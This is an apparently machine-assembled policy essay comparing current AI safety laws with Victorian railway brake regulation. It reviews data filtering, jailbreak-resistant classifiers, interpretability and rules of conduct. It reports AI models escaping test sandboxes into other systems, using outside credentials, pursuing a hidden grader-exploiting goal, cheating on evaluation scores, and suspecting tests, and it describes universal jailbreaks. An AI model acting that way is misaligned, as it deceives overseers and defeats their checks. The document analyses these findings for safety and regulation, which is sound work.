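The Act of 2015 put the burden of proof on the brake's supporters. The Secretary had to find that the requirement's benefits exceeded its costs or repeal it. PHMSA, the agency responsible for the rule, said in its withdrawal notice, *Hazardous Materials* (2018), that this left it no discretion. It admitted in the same notice that the tests still showed ECP brakes to be more effective than conventional ones, and that removing the requirement would "modestly reduce future safety performance".

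If Congress had instead kept the rule unless the railroads could show that ECP brakes were no better than distributed power, the panel's inconclusive verdict would have left the rule in place. Neither outcome would have added to what was known about the brake.

The burden of proof was only one reason the rule was withdrawn. The 2017 analysis assumed that the brake worked to some extent and still found that it cost more than twice what it returned. To keep the rule despite those figures, Congress would also have had to either make the railroads prove their claims about costs and savings or accept a poor return for the sake of preventing a disaster.

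Congress had assigned the burden of proof so that doubt counted against the rule. Railroads therefore gained nothing by releasing records that might favour the brake, and AAR had no reason to find a cheaper way to run the crash tests. This does not show bad faith, because wrecking long trains of tank cars is bound to be expensive. But the railroads said the rule would cost them $3 billion. If they believed that, they might have paid $100 million for a test, about 3 per cent of that sum, had they needed the evidence to escape the rule.

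Congress could have divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. It could have required the Department to prove that ECP trains stop sooner than trains with distributed power, and the railroads to support their complaints about reliability with complete records. A trial on ordinary routes would have supplied much of this evidence. The Department expected equipping 633 trains to cost $493 million, or about $780,000 each, so a trial with 20 trains might have cost around $16 million. Two years of service would have shown how often the brakes failed and how much fuel they saved. The trial probably would not have shown how many tank car punctures the brakes would prevent, because so few trains would be unlikely to have a serious derailment.

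## What AI law requires so far

AI laws are rarely as specific as the American brake rule of 2015, which required railroads to fit a particular type of brake. Most require developers of the largest models to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but leave its contents largely to the developer. This combines a disclosure requirement with a management-based rule.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Type of rule |
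|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Be able to shut a model down, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk, hire an outside auditor | Mostly a performance requirement, without a measure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents | Disclosure and management-based |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Disclosure and management-based |
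| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Broad performance requirement, met mainly through the developer's own plan |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a safety team, an outside audit and board oversight | Management-based, without legal force |

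### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone well beyond disclosure. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes its main duties. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut down the whole system. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required them to hire outside auditors and created a state board to set the auditing standards.

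The shutdown duty came closest to naming a technique. Like the Board of Trade's 1877 demand for brakes that applied themselves, it specified what the equipment had to do and left the design open. An inspector could have tested compliance by asking for a shutdown. The ban on unreasonable risk was much harder to test, because nobody has a measure for it comparable to a train's stopping distance, and a developer and a court could easily have disagreed about which risks were unreasonable.

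Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that audits or shutdown controls would fail. He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a developer used a model, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

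A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore does little to address his complaint that the earlier bill overlooked smaller models. The main change was in what the law required of the largest developers. This is defensible, because a disclosure requirement wastes less money than a ban if it is applied to the wrong models. But the change suggests that the strength of the duties mattered more to his decision than his veto message implied.

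### SB 53 and the developer's own plan

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and compared the AI industry with tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. Developers know the most about their own models, so making them share that knowledge would help lawmakers decide what else to require. SB 53 followed much of this advice. It became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

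*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, contains the central duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The section does not require any particular safeguard or define how much risk is too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers need only describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

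A developer must still follow its plan once it has published it. According to California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), a large developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its plan, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which gives customers, journalists and officials at least a chance to notice.

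The penalty for each violation is small for companies of this size, at no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

Every Victorian railway company had to answer the same questions in its brake returns, so readers could compare the companies with one another and with the Board of Trade's conditions. Under SB 53, developers describe their methods in their own terms, and California has no list of conditions to compare them with. The Committee noted that the reports developers already published about their models varied so widely that some models could look safer than others when they were not.

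The brake returns also recorded every time a brake failed when it was needed. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but its definition leaves out most near misses. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

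Several recent incidents would probably have fallen outside this definition. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. Unless someone was hurt or a model deceived its developer in the way the law describes, California would have had to rely on the companies to report these incidents voluntarily. Near misses like these are among the best evidence a regulator could have about which safeguards fail.

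The state's annual incident summaries, which begin in 2027, will also leave out the developers' names. Publicity put pressure on the slowest railways partly because the returns identified them.

### What the industry objected to, and what lawmakers removed

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed SB 53. It argued that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical events, such as a model escaping human control. It thought the bill would make developers plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario" instead of dealing with demonstrated harms, and that small companies would suffer most. It also warned that published reports would reveal business secrets and help attackers find weaknesses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed these objections with a letter from the bill's supporters, though both letters partly concern earlier drafts.

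Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies replied that developers had warned of serious risks and had already promised to manage them. They said the bill imposed no technical standards, applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training, and required little that those companies weren't already doing voluntarily.

The objection about small companies does not fit the final text. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The objection about secrets has more force, but developers may remove anything that would endanger trade secrets or security, and need to explain what they removed only as far as those concerns allow. The definition of catastrophic risk now sets a threshold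 of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. People could still argue over whether a model "materially" contributed.

The supporters' point about existing practice also weakens their case. If developers were already doing nearly everything the bill required, the bill could not make models much safer straight away. Its main benefit would be to make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its promises when competition increased.

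The bill did not require any particular safety technique, so nobody in this exchange argued about whether one worked. As a result, lawmakers did not learn which techniques the companies would have resisted, or why.

Lawmakers weakened the bill in response to opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made summaries of the risks from internal use of models confidential. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, so only the Legislature can now change that. Anthropic supported the bill, but several business associations still opposed it or wanted more changes.

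Legislators did not present transparency as sufficient. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the laws of this kind sought by safety advocates "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He explained that policymakers had been hard to persuade while AI still looked like an ordinary technology, and that good rules had been hard to design because it was unclear what form AI's effects would take.

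California also planned for little technical supervision. Its Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, including lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and secretaries, costing about $2 million a year. An office like this can check whether a developer has published its plan, but it would struggle to judge whether the plan is any good. The Board of Trade's inspectors, by contrast, were engineers who could examine a new junction themselves.

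### New York and the European Union

New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the basis of agreed amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

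The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning serious risk on a large scale, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Officials can also consider other facts, such as how many people and businesses use the model, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold, as the California working group noted with approval. These provisions partly answer Newsom's objection to judging models by size alone.

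Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act therefore requires testing, which California does not, but it does not specify which tests to run or what result counts as a pass. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

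The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must usually also bring in outside evaluators. The chapter gives examples of safety techniques, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse certain requests, but a developer may choose others that suit the risk.

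OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, so its refusal gave it more freedom over its methods but lost it a recognised way to show compliance. The Royal Commission of 1877 also wanted to let companies choose their methods, but it could specify the result it wanted as a stopping distance in yards.

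### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). According to Mascellino, the two-page document says companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an independent outsider check them too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

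The accord set no dates, but the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and agreed on several deadlines. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, each will announce how it plans to introduce controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

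These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January to learn what minimum standards the company has set for itself. If each company writes its own standards, a clean audit at one may mean less than a critical audit at another.

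Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord was meant to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". He also called it a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remain free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight" (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

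Wheeler's criticism is fair, but it also applies to much of SB 53, and the accord goes further than that law on audits. Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors in 2026, whereas California's legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 because of opposition to the bill. A voluntary audit is easier to accept because the company can narrow its scope or stop it. Still, these six will find it harder to argue that outside audits are unworkable.

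California's SB 53 could also give some of these promises legal force. If a large developer writes its new internal standards into the framework it publishes under the law, it must follow them or risk a penalty. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, a ban that could cover a false claim about an audit.

The White House AI task force may propose more requirements. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". It had no new law with which to enforce that warning.

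The government also reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a process for reviewing frontier systems must be public. They had a good case, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret review applies a strict standard, a weak one or none.

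### Bills that would give the government more power

Three bills before Congress would go much further than the accord. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, with power for the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
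- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models and would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet safety standards set by the government.

SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The oversight rule could become a technique requirement, depending on how officials specified it. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI.

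The Board of Trade's similar power over new railway lines helped to spread interlocking because inspectors knew what they required at a junction. A regulator of AI models would need to list its requirements before companies could prepare for its approval, and writing that list would probably revive the disagreements that SB 53 avoided.

### Content marking

Existing laws on marking AI output come much closer to naming a technique. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. There are exceptions, including for tools that only help with standard editing. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. Those providers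 must also offer the public a free tool that detects their marks. Both laws aim to help people recognise fakes and trace where they came from.

A provider can mark content in two main ways. It can attach a signed record of the content's origin to the file, or embed a faint signal, called a watermark, in the content itself. A record can hold precise details but can get lost when someone converts the file or posts it on a website. A watermark stays with the content but carries less information, and editing can weaken it.

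Text is the hardest to watermark because it has little room for a hidden signal. In a common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose words from one half. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured half, which should be about 50 per cent in ordinary text. Suppose the figure for marked text is 70 per cent. If each word is treated as a separate coin toss, the chance that unmarked text would score that high is less than one in 100 million for a passage of 200 words, but about one in 17 for a message of 20 words. Relying on such short messages would therefore lead to many false accusations. The method also works poorly when there is only one correct answer, as in a quotation or a sum.

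These limits help explain why the two laws word their standards carefully. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", also to the extent technically feasible. Neither law specifies a detection rate, a limit on false alarms or which edits a mark must survive.

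Parliament left a similar gap in 1868 when it required an "efficient" passenger alarm. That Act required an official to approve each method first, but the marking laws let a provider decide for itself what is feasible, and an authority can challenge the decision later. The marking laws also leave room for better methods, which the railways' common cord did not.

Most of the technical dispute is about how much a mark has to survive. Supporters can point out that a mark is useful even if a determined forger can defeat it, because most people who share AI images don't try to hide their origin. Sceptics can reply that the most harmful fakes come from the people most likely to avoid marking, and that people used to seeing labels might trust anything without one. Both points are sound, so marking is better suited to sorting ordinary content than to proving that a suspicious recording is genuine.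 The first draft of an EU code of practice on marking, published in December 2025, concluded that no single technique was enough and called for several layers, including both attached records and watermarks.

Marking also depends on other companies, much as brakes depended on other companies' carriages. If a website strips out the attached record, or a detector recognises only its owner's watermark, the provider's effort is largely wasted. Developers who publish a model's full workings for anyone to download also cannot make later users keep the marking switched on.

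California moved the start of its law from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 was due to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by that August until February 2027 to comply. Some delay was reasonable while the EU was still drafting its code, but a later date does not settle how good a provider's marking must be. Regulators could do that by putting marked and unmarked files through ordinary handling, such as resizing, compression and reposting, and publishing how many of each provider's marks survive and how often its detector raises a false alarm.

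## Alignment and safeguard techniques that might be required

California and the EU mostly let developers choose their own safeguards. A regulator who wanted to require specific techniques would have to decide which ones are good enough. Before training, a developer can remove hazardous material from the data. During training, it can teach the model written rules that put human control first. The developer can inspect the model's internal workings before release, and afterwards filter users' requests and the model's answers. The evidence is much better for data removal and filters, which limit what people can get from a model, than for inspection and written rules, which concern what a model might do on its own.

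### Removing hazardous material from training data

A model learns most of its facts from its training text, so a developer can try to keep dangerous facts out of the model by deleting the documents that contain them. Software flags documents that contain suspicious terms, and a small AI model then filters the flagged documents to determine which to remove.

The technique matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Someone with a copy can turn off its filters or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but cannot as easily add knowledge the model never learned.

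*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), later studies also found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power.

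The experiment measured knowledge with test questions and did not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information that a user supplied in the prompt. A model with web access could presumably look up the same information, so filtering helps most where the dangerous facts are hard to find.

Developers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of text, already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. In 2026, researchers were only beginning to test whether such models resist retraining as well as text models do.

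The main objection to filtering training data is that it also removes useful knowledge, since a vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions the alternative of producing two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also argue that filtering requests prevents the same misuse and is easier to correct, because fixing a mistake in the training data may require training the model again.

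A regulator could set a performance requirement instead of naming a technique. Testers would spend a fixed amount of computing power retraining a model on hazardous text, and the model's score on a secret test could then not exceed a set maximum. Developers could use any method that passed. Asking an unaltered model dangerous questions would be a much weaker test because it could miss hidden knowledge. Some developers use "unlearning" to try to remove knowledge after training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

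### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is usually a smaller AI model that reads each request and each answer and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. Developers write a list of what to allow and forbid, generate thousands of examples from it, and train the filter on them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters of this kind at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, 86 per cent worked without the filters and 4.4 per cent worked with them. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any forbidden question.

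Developers' main objections to filters are their cost and the number of harmless requests they block, and both objections became weaker within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a check using little computing power on all traffic and a thorough check only on suspicious exchanges. It blocked 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, or one in 2,000. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter with that error rate would still block about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Biologists and security researchers would probably make most of those harmless requests, so they would be blocked more often than the average suggests.

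The share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure of protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each prompt has a 4.4 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

The time skilled attackers need to break a model's safeguards is a better measure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so developers could not meet a rule that demanded an unbreakable model.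 A rule could instead set a minimum number of hours and let developers choose among filters, training the model to refuse, and checks on who may use it. Regulators would need to repeat the test after release, because attackers share what they learn.

Of the four, this is the strongest case for a performance requirement. The requirement would be very hard on developers of open-weight models. Because users can remove the filter, these developers would have to rely on removing data or on withholding the most dangerous models.

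### Inspecting a model's internal workings

Inspecting a model's internals matters because a model could behave well in every test and still have learned something harmful. A language model contains many layers of simple units called neurons. For every token the model reads, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, that affects later layers. If researchers knew what each neuron did, they could look for something harmful before it appeared in the model's behavior.

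For years most researchers thought it was hopeless to interpret neural networks one neuron at a time. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, which meant they were studying an approximation of the original model.

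Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers could trace a model's workings using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder units. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it studied. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as one job.

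In November, his colleagues published more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of one model's neuron activations, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron examined. Another model used these descriptions to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. That is impressive, but it would still produce many false alarms in an inspection. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not it fires, about 50 passages would be wrongly flagged for each one that really triggers it.

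Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

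The sharpest reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An inspector would therefore have more to read in a larger model, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

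Understanding single neurons is also different from finding a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The experiment had only one model and four teams, so it cannot show how much access to the internals helped beyond access to the training data. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours planted by researchers, but that purpose-built classifiers usually detected harmful text better than neurons did.

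Regulators could base a performance requirement for inspection on these experiments. A regulator could give a developer's inspectors a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, without saying which were which, and require them to find most of the faults with few false alarms. The developer might pass by studying neurons, autoencoders or training data. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and nobody can yet specify what a sound model should look like inside. An AI regulator could not yet fail a model on inspection alone as confidently as the Board of Trade's inspectors could refuse a new junction.

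### Rules of conduct that put human control first

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. It runs to 37 pages, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the code's single overriding aim as keeping humans in meaningful control of AI. The code forbids models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with offensive cyber operations. It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

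A written rule has no effect on a model until the developer trains the model on it. A common method is to create situations in which the rule applies, have people or another model judge possible answers against it, and train the model to prefer the better ones. Microsoft had not yet trained a model on its draft code. It planned to revise the code by the end of the year and use it for models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the code works.

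Research on other companies' rules shows where problems are likely. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. The answers of 12 leading models differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. Three AI models asked to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules agreed only moderately with one another. Ranking human control first would settle some of these conflicts, but it would not settle what counts as control when a user, an employer and the developer want different things.

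Developers also disagree about how obedient a model should be, because a model that always obeys will serve whoever controls it, including someone trying to seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's rules for its models, also forbids undermining legitimate human oversight, but lets a model refuse an order it finds seriously wrong. A law requiring developers to put human control first would have to specify whether a model may refuse such an order.

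If a developer barely uses a code in training, the code could become something to show after an accident, like the printed railway rules that Colonel Rich distrusted. Parts of a code could become performance requirements. To test the rule on shutdown, an inspector could interrupt a model partway through each of 300 varied tasks. If it stopped every time, the inspector could be about 95 per cent confident that it fails to stop in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases. For parts without a comparable test, such as "meaningful control", a regulator could do little more than make the developer publish the code and its own evidence of compliance.

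### Does AI have anything like the Newark trials?

At Newark, engineers could rank rival brakes by stopping distance alone. No trial has compared the four techniques this way, and no single figure could rank them because they prevent different harms. Methods that do the same job are easier to compare, and researchers have begun comparing them.

The closest match is an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten failures that tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain a small open model to behave better. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one advanced chip.

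The scoring made it hard to score well by improving on one test alone. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests but only 10 per cent on a third scored 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 57. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, and kept one further test secret from the agents.

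The leading method beat the untreated model on the secret test for all ten failures. Most of the gains also appeared in longer simulated conversations, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the humans could not, and that the best of roughly 150 scored attempts will include some luck.

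In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten failures at once. The retraining used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training.

These results make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody can reduce the ten failures at reasonable cost. They are much weaker evidence about other failures. The agents succeeded by trying many methods and reading the scores, which they could not do for a failure that had no test. When the agents used only one test for a failure, the improvement did not generalise. Results on ten measured failures could likewise be a poor guide to one that nobody has measured. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. In the joint experiment, the researchers rejected methods that did this,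 but they could check only the failures on their list.

Rare or slow failures would be especially hard to handle this way. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, the agents would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and they would have to repeat the test for each method they tried. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive later training for other purposes.

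The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. But these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that made more effort might manipulate a test that a regulator relied on.

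### Models that suspect a test

The Victorian complaint about fair-weather brake trials could be met by testing ordinary trains in winter without notice. This remedy works less well for AI, because a model may recognise a test from the wording of a request or from details that seem unrealistic.

Anthropic's November 2026 findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to judge a model's safety from tests. Anthropic ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an article on the computer security news site Help Net Security, reports that the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour with serious consequences as low. But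 Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent could therefore mean that the model has become safer, that it has become better at spotting tests, or both. A model that mentions the possibility of a test is not necessarily pretending, because it might have behaved the same way anyway.

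In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. If a regulator ran 1,000 such trials, only about 40 would show how the model behaves when it does not consider that possibility. If the model never misbehaved in 1,000 trials, the regulator could normally be 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad behaviour was below about 0.3 per cent. With 40 trials, the regulator could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 7 per cent. Even that assumes that the 40 trials resemble ordinary use, and they may instead be the easiest cases.

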